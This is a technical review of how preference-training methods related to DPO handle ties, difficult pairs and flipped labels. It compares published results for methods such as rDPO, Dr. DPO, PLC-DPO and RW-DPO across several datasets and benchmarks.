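|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, BLEURT | 61.6 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| French to English, BLEURT | 74.8 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Reddit summaries, win rate | 37.5% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 68.0% | 71.5% |

(The first row leaves out one plain DPO model that scored 67.7 by writing translations three times as long as the human ones.)

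Ties lowered plain DPO's best score on all three tasks, but not by much. A win rate measured on 256 test summaries has a standard error of about 3 points from chance alone, and each setting ran only once. Comparisons at the same β are more convincing. On the summaries, the model trained with ties had the lower win rate at all six values of β tested for both versions, by 1 to 7 points.

One reason is that ties keep the model closer to its reference. If judges split evenly on a pair, the ideal margin is zero, so the model should leave the relative probability of the two responses unchanged. Chen, Yang and colleagues measured this distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability. At β = 0.1, adding ties to the summary data reduced the divergence from 27 to 17.

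A lower β can make up for some of this, and the best β fell from 0.07 to 0.04 when the data included ties. But models trained with ties did worse at nearly every divergence from the reference. On the summaries, for example, the model trained without ties won 66.4% of comparisons at a divergence of 38, compared with 63.3% at 35 for the model trained with ties.

Choosing ties by a model's margin could also have picked pairs that have a clear winner but are hard to learn. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected summaries in every tied pair and trained again. The win rate was 60.9% with the swapped labels and 58.6% with the original ones, a difference that chance could explain. The labels on these pairs therefore seem to have contained little useful information.

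### Giving the preference model a third outcome

The Bradley-Terry model behind DPO has no way to record a tie. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended it by assuming that a judge notices a difference only when it exceeds a threshold α, and otherwise declares a tie. If response A leads response B by a margin of m, then

P(A preferred) = σ(m − α)

P(B preferred) = σ(−m − α)

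P(tie) = [exp(2α) − 1] × σ(m − α) × σ(−m − α)

When α = 0, ties have zero probability and the formulas reduce to the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Yang and colleagues set α to log 3, about 1.1, so two equally good responses tie half of the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 3, A wins 87% of the time, B wins 2% and they tie 11%.

Training works as in plain DPO, with the DPO margin in the place of m. For a tied pair, the gradient coefficient becomes

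β [σ(α − m) − σ(α + m)]

This is zero at a margin of 0, −0.37 β at a margin of 1 and −0.85 β at a margin of 3. It therefore pulls the margin back towards zero from either side, whereas plain DPO keeps pushing it in the direction of an arbitrary label. The second variant uses Roger Davidson's 1970 model, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. This variant has a similar but weaker effect.

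On Chinese to English, both variants matched plain DPO trained on clear pairs only, and stayed closer to the reference model. The French to English results are less favourable than the BLEURT scores suggest. BLEURT was also used to rank the training pairs, and Chen, Yang and colleagues found that some models learned to get high scores with long, repetitive translations. On COMET, another automatic measure, plain DPO reached 86.5 whether or not it was trained on ties, while the best Rao-Kupper and Davidson models reached 86.1 and 86.3. On the summaries, the Rao-Kupper variant had a lower best win rate than plain DPO trained on the same ties.

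Any gains may not come from the ties alone, because the Rao-Kupper variant also changes the loss on clear pairs. At a margin of 3, a clear pair has a gradient coefficient of 0.13 β in the variant and 0.05 β in plain DPO, so training keeps widening its margin for longer. The comparison doesn't include a Rao-Kupper run trained only on clear pairs, which would have separated the two effects.

Ties made a larger difference to how the models scored new comparisons. Chen, Yang and colleagues computed margins on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of Chinese-to-English translations held out of training. These are the results at β = 0.1.

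| Training | Margin on new clear pairs (mean ± standard deviation) | Margin on new tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Plain DPO with ties | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper variant with ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

The model trained only on clear pairs was as confident about near-ties as about clear differences, and usually gave one of two nearly equal translations a preference probability close to 100%. Even plain DPO, which has no way to represent a tie, made much less extreme predictions when its training data included ambiguous pairs. This fits the theoretical argument that such pairs help a model learn which features don't matter.

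### Replacing informative pairs with ties

In one of their August 2026 tests of PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues replaced 5 to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with ties, pairs whose responses had received exactly the same score, and randomly labelled one response in each as chosen. Unlike adding ties, this removes informative pairs. They then trained models on each version of the data with plain DPO and with PLC-DPO, which can weaken or reverse a pair's effect on training.

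With no added ties, PLC-DPO won 58.3% of comparisons with plain DPO, 8.3 points above an even result. This lead was 10.7 points at a tie rate of 5%, 9.7 at 10%, 14.4 at 20% and 18.5 at 30%. These are averages over three sets of prompts, one of which, Vicuna, has only 80 prompts. In a separate test, plain DPO's win rate on Vicuna had a standard deviation of 7.8 points between random seeds. The small changes in the lead at tie rates up to 10% could therefore be chance, but chance is less likely to explain the total rise of about 10 points.

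This lead alone doesn't show how much worse plain DPO became, because the baseline changed too. At each tie rate, PLC-DPO competed with a DPO model trained on the same data. If PLC-DPO's quality had stayed constant, and win rates combine as in the Bradley-Terry model, DPO trained with 30% ties would win about 39% of comparisons with DPO trained on the original data. The same calculation with RE-PO, another method in the test, gives 45%, because its win rate rose only from 46.8% to 51.6%. Both methods also lost 30% of their informative pairs, so they may have become worse too, in which case DPO declined more than these figures suggest.

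The experiments with flipped labels offer a rough check. A random label on a tied pair favours each response half the time, so replacing 30% of pairs with ties should weaken the overall training signal about as much as flipping 15% of labels. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the earlier results imply a win rate of about 43% after one epoch at that flip rate. This lies between the two estimates, although Cho and colleagues don't name the model they used for the tie test.

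In all of these experiments, a single scorer decided what counts as a tie. Pulling the margin to zero makes sense if both responses are equally good for everyone. But if, on the necklace question, one group of users clearly prefers the long answer and another the short one, a zero margin leaves both groups with a model that has no preference between the answers.

### Leaving out the pairs that models find hardest

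Some pairs have a clear winner that a given model can't recognise, for instance because the worse of two long proofs contains one subtle mistake. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that such pairs harm DPO by exceeding the model's capacity.

To test whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair, the researchers first recorded when models learned each of 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. A pair counted as learned from the step after which its margin stayed above 0.4. Across 40 runs with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, the models learned the pairs in a similar order, even when the training data differed.

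Recording the step at which each pair is learned would require evaluating the whole dataset after every update, so Gao, Li and colleagues used validation loss instead, which requires less computation. They split the dataset into two halves, trained a DPO model on each, and computed each model's loss on the half it had not seen. They did this for three random splits and ranked the pairs by their average loss. The correlation between average validation loss and the average step at which a pair was learned was at least 0.92 for each of the four models.

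Pairs have the highest losses when the predictions of models trained on other data most strongly contradict their labels, so ranking pairs by loss can't separate difficult pairs from those with flipped labels or labels that reflect unusual tastes.

Gao, Li and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. They compared three versions of the data: all pairs in random order, all pairs from easy to difficult, and only the easiest 50 or 60% in random order. They used the learning rate that worked best for plain DPO on all pairs. To evaluate the trained models, they used the reward model ArmoRM to compare their responses to 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo's.

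When training moved from easy to difficult pairs, win rates rose at first and then fell once it reached the difficult ones. Gao, Li and colleagues report that the difficult pairs lowered the overall win rate on UltraFeedback by 9.4%, apparently meaning percentage points. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as training on them in order of difficulty, so the gain came mainly from leaving out the difficult pairs.

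Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, in order from easy to difficult. They compared it with published results for plain DPO on standard benchmarks that use GPT-4 models as judges.

| Win rate | Mistral-7B, plain DPO | Mistral-7B, easiest half | Llama-3-8B, plain DPO | Llama-3-8B, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
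| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |

Some of the AlpacaEval 2 gain comes from longer responses, which Gao, Li and colleagues list as a limitation. They also chose the 50% cut-off after seeing results on the same 805 prompts, which makes these gains look somewhat better than they would on new prompts. The Arena-Hard gains don't have this problem because that benchmark has its own prompts.

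### Are difficult pairs just mislabelled?

To test whether most difficult pairs had flipped labels, Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k and trained Mistral-7B on the result. Performance still declined when training reached those pairs. Changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into every batch didn't prevent the decline either. They concluded that difficult pairs are not necessarily data errors.

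That conclusion is reasonable, but the test can only rule out that most of the labels were wrong. Suppose that in every 100 pairs, 20 of the 40 most difficult had flipped labels. Reversing all 40 would correct those 20 and corrupt the other 20, leaving the number of errors unchanged. The test can't detect ambiguous pairs either, because a random label is still random after it is reversed.

Argilla-dpo-mix-7k also has relatively few errors. The decline was larger on UltraFeedback, and Gao, Li and colleagues link this to the wrong labels that others had found there. But when they used ArmoRM to correct UltraFeedback's labels, plain DPO's length-adjusted win rate rose by less than one point on both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Wrong labels that ArmoRM can detect therefore explain little of the 12-point and 7-point gains from dropping half of the data.

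Comparing models of different sizes gives better evidence for the capacity explanation. Gao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, from easy to difficult pairs, and fitted a curve to the win rates from ten runs per model. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for the smallest model to 81% for the largest. Whether a label is wrong does not depend on the model's size, so this suggests that some of the difficult pairs were correctly labelled but beyond the smaller models.

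Larger models may also tolerate bad labels better, as they did in Im and Li's experiments. A larger model could therefore train on more of the difficult pairs before the mislabelled ones did any harm, even if it learned nothing from the correctly labelled ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a dataset in which people had checked the labels of the difficult pairs.

### Pairs that the reference model orders wrongly

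A pair can also be hard to learn because the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues studied this in 2024 using ranking accuracy, which, unlike pairwise accuracy, requires the model to give the chosen response the higher probability.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that most of the preference-trained models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO, a 2023 model, reached 42% on data with labels from several people, while perfect optimisation would have given a median of 99% over a range of values of β. Length explains part of the gap, since chosen responses are often longer and every additional word lowers a response's probability. But after adjusting for length, the model reached only 54%, compared with an ideal of 98%. The researchers also followed individual pairs during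 DPO training and found that it rarely corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

The loss helps to explain why. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability that is higher than the chosen response's by c. The chosen response becomes more probable only when its log-probability has gained more than c relative to the rejected response's, which means a margin above βc. With β at 0.1, the margin must exceed 0.5 if c is 5, and 5 if c is 50, which is plausible for long responses. At a margin of 5, the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.007, and its gradient coefficient to about 1% of its initial value. Because the coefficient depends only on the margin, plain DPO gives no extra weight to pairs where the model is still more likely to write the worse response.

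A lower β reduces the margin required, but the chosen response still has to gain the same amount of log-probability. A model can also improve without reversing many pairs, because its own responses usually differ from both responses in the dataset. Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

### What models may lose without these pairs

A model may learn fine distinctions from close and difficult comparisons, since it soon gets the easy ones right. If so, removing the difficult ones could reduce quality in ways that a general win rate doesn't measure. Gao, Li and colleagues trained four models on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, and all four did worse on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, than they did with plain DPO.

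| GSM8K score | Plain DPO | Easiest half only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.4% | 43.7% |

They give two reasons for the large drop on Mistral-7B. Maths questions are often among the difficult pairs, so the filter removed many of them. The model also often wrote the correct answer in a conversational style instead of the format the test requires, so not all of the drop reflects worse maths. Keeping the easiest 60% of the data brought its score back to 28.6%, which suggests that removing a fairly small group of pairs caused most of the drop.

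Scores also fell outside maths. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning, including GSM8K, fell by 0.8 to 2.1 points on three of the models and rose by 0.6 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Liu, Ma and colleagues saw similar losses on Llama-3.2-3B when they removed high-loss pairs. Both results support keeping at least some difficult pairs, particularly if the model will be used for more than conversation.

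Keeping near-ties didn't raise plain DPO's scores on any of the three tasks, but it made the model far less confident about new comparisons that were nearly equal. This matters more if developers use the model's margins to judge responses than if they only want it to write good ones.

Dropping a pair is also the most extreme way to reduce its influence. A method that only lowers the weight of doubtful pairs could keep much of what the model learns from them, as in the earlier example with accuracy and length.

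## Experiments that weight pairs unequally

If equal weighting causes part of the harm from bad labels, changing only the weights should reduce that harm when the model and corrupted data stay the same. The most direct test so far supports this. With 10 to 30% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, plain DPO had an average win rate of 40.7% against a model trained on the original labels. The win rate was 45.3% for the better of two corrections that treat all pairs alike, and about 54% for two methods that weight pairs individually. But one of those two methods showed almost no improvement over plain DPO on two other datasets with their original labels, and published results conflict on how well several of the methods work.

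### Corrections that treat every pair alike

Global corrections change the loss but keep the weights equal, so they are a useful control. If they worked as well as per-pair weighting, the equal weights would not be the problem.

Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε, and mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite one:

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

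Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the opposite label's loss instead, and rescales the result so that random flips cancel on average:

[−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The formulas change the gradient coefficient in opposite directions, though they look alike. This table leaves out the factor β and assumes a flip rate of 10%.

| Loss | Gradient coefficient | At m = 3 | At m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
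| Plain DPO | σ(−m) | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| cDPO | σ(−m) − ε | −0.053 | 0.853 |
| rDPO | σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.172 | 1.078 |

The cDPO coefficient reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and is negative above it, so training reduces any margin larger than that. The rDPO coefficient never falls below 0.125, so training keeps widening the margins of pairs that the model already orders as labelled. With both methods, the contradicted pair's coefficient is still 0.905 larger than the other pair's, exactly as in plain DPO.

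Random flips shrink the margins that DPO learns, and cDPO shrinks them further. If 95% of judges prefer a response and 20% of labels are flipped, plain DPO fits a margin of 1.21, compared with 2.94 without flips, and cDPO with the correct flip rate fits only 0.67. With enough labels, rDPO would fit 2.94.

### Weights that follow the margin

Per-pair methods need a way to identify labels that may be wrong. Most use the margin, on the assumption that a partly trained model is more likely to rank a pair in the opposite order from its label when the label is wrong than when it is right.

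Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity over all pairs, so pairs with a low loss count for more. A smaller β′ makes the weights differ more. In a toy example with one clean pair (loss 0.1) and one flipped pair (loss 1.0), a β′ of 0.1 gives weights of about 2 and 0, while the default β′ of 1 gives 1.42 and 0.58. The formula gives the reweighting that makes the recorded labels look most probable, although Wu and colleagues present it as preparing for the worst case.

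At Dr. DPO's default setting, a pair's total push is proportional to σ(m)σ(−m), which is the same at a margin of 3 as at −3. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the ten flipped ones would supply 10% of the summed coefficients at every margin, compared with 69% in plain DPO at a margin of 3. But σ(m)σ(−m) is largest at a margin of 0. If 20 of the clean pairs were replaced by ambiguous ones with margins of 0, the ambiguous pairs would supply 58% of the total, compared with 44% in plain DPO. Dr. DPO therefore limits the influence of flipped labels but increases that of ambiguous pairs. It also reduces the influence of correctly labelled pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

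*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the wDPO paper, combines two adjustments within each batch. After the first 30% of training, the method adds some of the opposite label's loss to a few pairs. The gradient coefficient of such a pair is σ(−m) − w, which is the cDPO formula with a separate w for each pair instead of a shared ε. Only the most strongly contradicted pairs get a positive w. A pair whose margin is at least 1 above the lowest in its batch has w = 0, and the average w over the batch can't exceed 0.3. The method then lowers the highest 30% of losses part of the way to the level of the rest, which weakens the gradients of difficult pairs without removing them.

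ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, combines a loss designed for noisy labels with repeated filtering. As Luo and colleagues describe it, ROPO learns a weight for each pair under a limit on how much of the data to keep, and it can drop a pair but never reverse its label. FA-DPO uses logistic regression to predict the probability that a pair's label is flipped from measurable features of the pair. That should help if, for example, annotators tend to mislabel pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, but Luo and colleagues point out that FA-DPO's statistical guarantee holds only if the regression describes the errors correctly.

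PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, can strengthen, reverse or neutralise a pair. It subtracts the recent average margin from the pair's margin and divides by the recent standard deviation, which gives a standardised margin z. It then computes three scores, with a fixed constant added to each:

clean: z/0.55

flipped: −z/0.55

tied: −|z|/1.15

A softmax function turns these scores into three shares that add up to 1. The shares weight the pair's usual loss, the loss for the opposite label, and a third loss that pulls the margin towards 0. The method then blends the result with plain DPO. The correction can make up at most 85% of the mixture, and reaches that only when one of the three states clearly dominates. The first 7% of training is plain DPO, because early margins contain little information.

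Because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, a pair with a small positive margin gets a negative z once most margins are well above zero. PLC-DPO then counts that pair as evidence of a flip, even though the model agrees with the label.

### RW-DPO step by step

RW-DPO, by Luo and colleagues, puts each pair's reliability w into the probability of the recorded label:

w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m)

A reliability of 1 gives plain DPO, 0.5 removes the pair's influence, and 0 reverses the label. If every pair had the same reliability, 1 − ε, the formula would be Copas's global correction.

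The training data don't include the reliabilities, so RW-DPO has to estimate them along with the model. Without a restriction, the best fit would give a reliability of 0 to every pair whose label disagrees with the model, including pairs the model has not learned yet. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for lowering a pair's reliability, w, below 1. The penalty rises steeply at first, so w stays at exactly 1 when the disagreement is mild. It then levels off, so under some settings overwhelming disagreement can fully reverse the label.

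For the language model, training began with 43 updates of plain DPO out of 621. From then on, each batch went through the same steps:

1. Compute every pair's margin and divide it by a robust measure of the spread of the 2,000 most recent margins. Unlike PLC-DPO, this does not subtract the average, so a negative value always means that the model contradicts the label.
2. Keep w at 1 if the scaled margin is above −0.85, a threshold that Luo and colleagues call the cut.
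3. Otherwise lower w by an amount that depends on the disagreement. With their settings, a scaled margin of −2 gives a reliability of about 0.64, and no reliability can fall below 0.54.
4. Take a DPO step with these reliabilities, using the original margins rather than the scaled ones.

A reliability of 0.5 gives a pair no influence, so a pair with a reliability of 0.64 keeps only about 27% of its gradient when its margin is near 0. With a spread of 1.5, a margin of −3 becomes a scaled margin of −2, and the gradient coefficient falls from 0.953 to 0.033. But the reliability never drops below 0.5, so the method didn't reverse any labels in the language-model experiment.

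In simulations, which of two fixed cuts worked better depended on the flip rate. With 10% random flips, a cut of 0.85 gave a relative error of 0.409, worse than plain DPO's 0.364, while a cut of 1.25 reduced it to 0.241. With 30% flips, the cut of 0.85 did better, with an error of 0.497, compared with 0.622 for 1.25 and 0.728 for plain DPO. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate therefore needs reliable validation data to choose the cut.

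### UltraFeedback with flipped labels

Luo and colleagues compared five of these methods using the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment described earlier, with the same data in the same order for each method. The table gives each method's win rate against plain DPO trained on the original labels, measured on 2,000 new prompts after two epochs.

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean, 10–30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
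| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 40.7% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 36.8% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 54.1% |

RW-DPO's lead over plain DPO grows from 2.8 points with no flipped labels to 20.6 points at a 30% flip rate, and PLC-DPO's lead grows similarly. We would expect this if both methods counteract the flipped labels. Differences of a point or two between RW-DPO and PLC-DPO mean little, because RW-DPO's result at the 30% flip rate had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over three seeds.

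rDPO regained 3.5 of the 4.1 points lost at a flip rate of 10%, but only 5.5 of the 15.5 lost at 30%, even though Luo and colleagues gave it the true flip rate, which a developer would not know. Treating all pairs alike therefore left most of the loss unrecovered at high flip rates. The result for cDPO fits the calculation that cDPO shrinks margins a second time.

Both per-pair methods also beat plain DPO on the original labels, possibly because UltraFeedback already contains enough labelling errors for them to help. When Cho and colleagues checked 8,000 held-out pairs, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the rejected response higher in 22.9% of them. But the win rates were also computed with a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, so part of the gain may come from training towards responses that this model scores highly.

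The results after one epoch are less favourable.

| Method, one epoch | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 37.8% | 33.6% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| rDPO | – | 34.1% | 30.1% | 26.8% |
| PLC-DPO | 48.5% | 44.8% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| RW-DPO, cut of 0.5 | 48.8% | 46.2% | 40.1% | 31.6% |

Here the per-pair methods do decline as the labels get worse, and their lead over plain DPO shrinks from about 11 points to 5 or 6. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the weights depending on the model's own margins, which only become informative after enough training. The large lead without added flips also suggests that the methods speed up training. After one epoch on the original labels, both methods came close to the result that plain DPO reached after two. Neither paper reports how far these models had moved from the reference model, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from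 a larger change rather than a better one.

The one-epoch results also show why rDPO made no difference early on. Near a margin of 0, rDPO multiplies every coefficient by the same number, 1/(1 − 2ε). Training uses the AdamW optimiser, which adjusts the size of each update and so cancels most of this shared factor.

### Flips in Anthropic's dialogues

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Pythia-2.8B with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the chosen responses in the dataset.

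| Method | Pairwise accuracy, 0% flipped | Pairwise accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, 0% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO did best on both measures, and its lead in win rate grew from 2 points to nearly 13. At a flip rate of 40%, it stayed closer to the reference model than plain DPO, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 7.96 compared with 8.32, so its lead didn't come from moving further away.

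However, Dr. DPO's win rate was 5 points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none. Downweighting suspicious pairs could at best limit the damage from the flips and therefore can't explain an improvement. Differences between single training runs are a more likely cause, so the size of the lead at 40% is uncertain. On Llama2-13B, a larger model from 2023, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons, rDPO 60.5%, plain DPO 59.1% and cDPO 53.5%.

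### Safety training and unfamiliar benchmarks

Most of these tests use prompts similar to the training data. Liu and colleagues also tested models on four safety benchmarks not used in training, which gives better evidence about generalisation. They trained four models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, using its safety labels to decide which response counted as chosen.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rates on the dataset's own test prompts. The next five columns give the share of responses that a safety classifier, MD-Judge, considered unsafe. The last column averages the four external benchmarks over MD-Judge and a second classifier, Nemotron Safety Guard. (These averages are calculated from the individual scores, and differ slightly from the ones in the paper.)

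| Method | Win rate | Unsafe, PKU test | Do-Not-Answer | HarmBench | HH-RLHF | Salad Bench | External average, both classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.8% | 67.5% | 54.6% | 87.5% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Plain DPO | 69.2% | 26.6% | 14.2% | 41.0% | 23.1% | 31.6% | 22.0% |
| IPO | 70.2% | 26.8% | 14.3% | 33.5% | 21.7% | 30.1% | 18.6% |
| cDPO | 59.5% | 37.9% | 22.4% | 61.0% | 30.3% | 42.5% | 31.7% |
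| rDPO | 82.1% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 6.9% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 82.5% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| CompassDPO | 84.0% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 1.4% |

The improvements carry over to the external benchmarks, but unequal weights account for little of them. rDPO, which uses equal loss weights, achieves about nine tenths of CompassDPO's improvement over plain DPO. CompassDPO's advantage over Dr. DPO is even smaller than its advantage over rDPO. The HarmBench scores come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 prompts, so the difference between 2.0% and 1.5% would be a single response.

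A model can also get a low score for unsafe responses by refusing too much, since one that refused every request would never give an unsafe answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't specifically address excessive refusals. The strong result for rDPO may have a similar cause, because its coefficient stays high enough to keep pushing the model towards the safer response after plain DPO has almost stopped.

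In a separate test on Pythia-2.8B, Liu and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels. Plain DPO's win rate fell from 44.2% to 41.8%, and CompassDPO's from 59.9% to 55.1%. They describe CompassDPO as degrading more gracefully, which is true of the share of responses that MD-Judge counted as unsafe. That share rose by 9 points with CompassDPO, from 13.0% to 22.1%, and by 12 points with plain DPO, from 57.1% to 69.1%. But CompassDPO's lead in win rate shrank from 15.7 points without added flips to about 13 points at each of the other flip rates.

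Most of the gain was therefore present before any labels were deliberately corrupted. It could come from errors already in the dataset, from difficult pairs, or from another effect of the method on training. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, the per-pair methods' lead after two epochs grew with the flip rate, which links that lead more closely to wrong labels.

### Fifty-seven comparisons with plain DPO

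Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO more widely than anyone has tested the other methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for one epoch on up to four datasets, without adding flipped labels, and compared each model with one trained by plain DPO on the same data. They made 57 comparisons across different sets of test prompts, all with the same settings for each method.

The experiments include RE-PO and γ-PO. RE-PO estimates the probability that each label is flipped and uses it to split the pair's weight between the original and reversed preferences. γ-PO gives each pair its own target margin.

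| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | Mean of all 57 | Worst of all 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rDPO" | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% | 36.9% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 36.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| γ-PO | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 42.5% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 12.7% |
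| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% | 41.2% |

(The name "rDPO" is in quotation marks because Cho and colleagues cite a paper on controlling response length for it. It may not be the flip correction of Chowdhury and colleagues.)

PLC-DPO has the best mean, but its lead comes entirely from two of the four datasets. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, it did no better than plain DPO. Its largest gain was on HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's data that replaces the original chosen responses with better, model-generated ones. Labels there should rarely be wrong, so label correction is unlikely to explain the 74% win rate.

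Cho and colleagues flipped labels in the two datasets where PLC-DPO had shown no benefit, and PLC-DPO then clearly beat plain DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar, its win rate over plain DPO rose from 50.0% to 56.5% at a flip rate of 20% and 72.3% at 30%. On ORPO-mix, it rose from 50.9% to 60.5% and 69.5%. Part of the rise reflects plain DPO getting worse, since it was trained on the same flipped labels. The results still support the UltraFeedback finding that per-pair weighting helps most when many labels are wrong, and suggest that it may do little when most are right.

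To test naturally noisy labels, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the original HH-RLHF data. PLC-DPO won 56.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, ROPO 53.1% and "rDPO" 52.0%. With continued training, every method got worse. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's responses, which were worse than what the starting model could already write. PLC-DPO delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, because reweighting pairs can't improve the responses in them.

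### Giving some pairs a weight of zero

Data cleaning is the simplest form of unequal weighting, since dropped pairs get a weight of zero and the rest keep equal weights. ROPO's results suggest that this can help or hurt, depending on how many labels are wrong. With the original Nectar labels, ROPO won 25.9% of comparisons with plain DPO on three benchmarks. It won 56.5% at a flip rate of 20%, and 69.3% at 30%, about as many as PLC-DPO.

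Luo and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations, where the correct answer is known. Dropping the comparisons with the least probable labels was the worst method on clean data, but it had a lower relative error than plain DPO when labels were flipped at random (0.304 against 0.364 with 10% flipped, and 0.412 against 0.728 with 30%). When only clear-cut comparisons had flipped labels, dropping pairs estimated the direction of the preferences almost as well as RW-DPO, with an angle error of 0.095 radians against 0.092.

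Dropping pairs works in that last case because a wrong label on an easy comparison stands out. On close comparisons, filtering often removes honest minority votes rather than wrong labels. It can also remove difficult pairs with correct labels, which may be why training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback lowered maths scores.

Cho and colleagues also object to filtering because a flipped pair still contains useful information if the method can reverse it. But mistakenly reversing a correct label does more damage than deleting it, because reversal trains the model in the wrong direction, while deletion only removes the pair's influence. In the language-model experiment, RW-DPO matched PLC-DPO without reversing any labels, so reversal isn't always necessary.

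### Why papers rank the methods differently

The next table shows each method's change in win rate relative to plain DPO, in percentage points. Because the baselines and judges differ between columns, the sizes of the changes can't be compared across columns, but their signs and the order of the methods within each column can.

| Method | Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback, mean of 10–30% flips | Wu and colleagues, HH-RLHF, 40% flips | Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, no added flips | Cho and colleagues, 57 comparisons, no added flips |
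|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | −3.9 | −3.3 | −9.7 | – |
| rDPO | +4.6 | +4.5 | +12.9 | +5.5, possibly a different method |
| Dr. DPO | – | +12.7 | +13.3 | +0.3 |
| ROPO | – | – | – | −3.3 |
| CompassDPO | – | – | +14.8 | – |
| PLC-DPO | +13.3 | – | – | +10.5 |
| RW-DPO | +13.4 | – | – | – |

The results for cDPO are the most consistent. It did worse than plain DPO in all three papers here that include it. The results for Dr. DPO conflict the most, since it was far better than plain DPO in two papers and no better in the third.

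The choice of β may explain much of that conflict. Wu and colleagues used 0.1, and Cho and colleagues used 0.01. Suppose half of the pairs have moved 20 in log-probability toward their label and half have moved 20 away from it. At β = 0.1, their margins are 2 and −2, and Dr. DPO gives them weights of 1.76 and 0.24. At β = 0.01, the margins are 0.2 and −0.2, and the weights are 1.10 and 0.90, which is close to the equal weighting of plain DPO. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO avoid this problem by dividing the margins by their spread.

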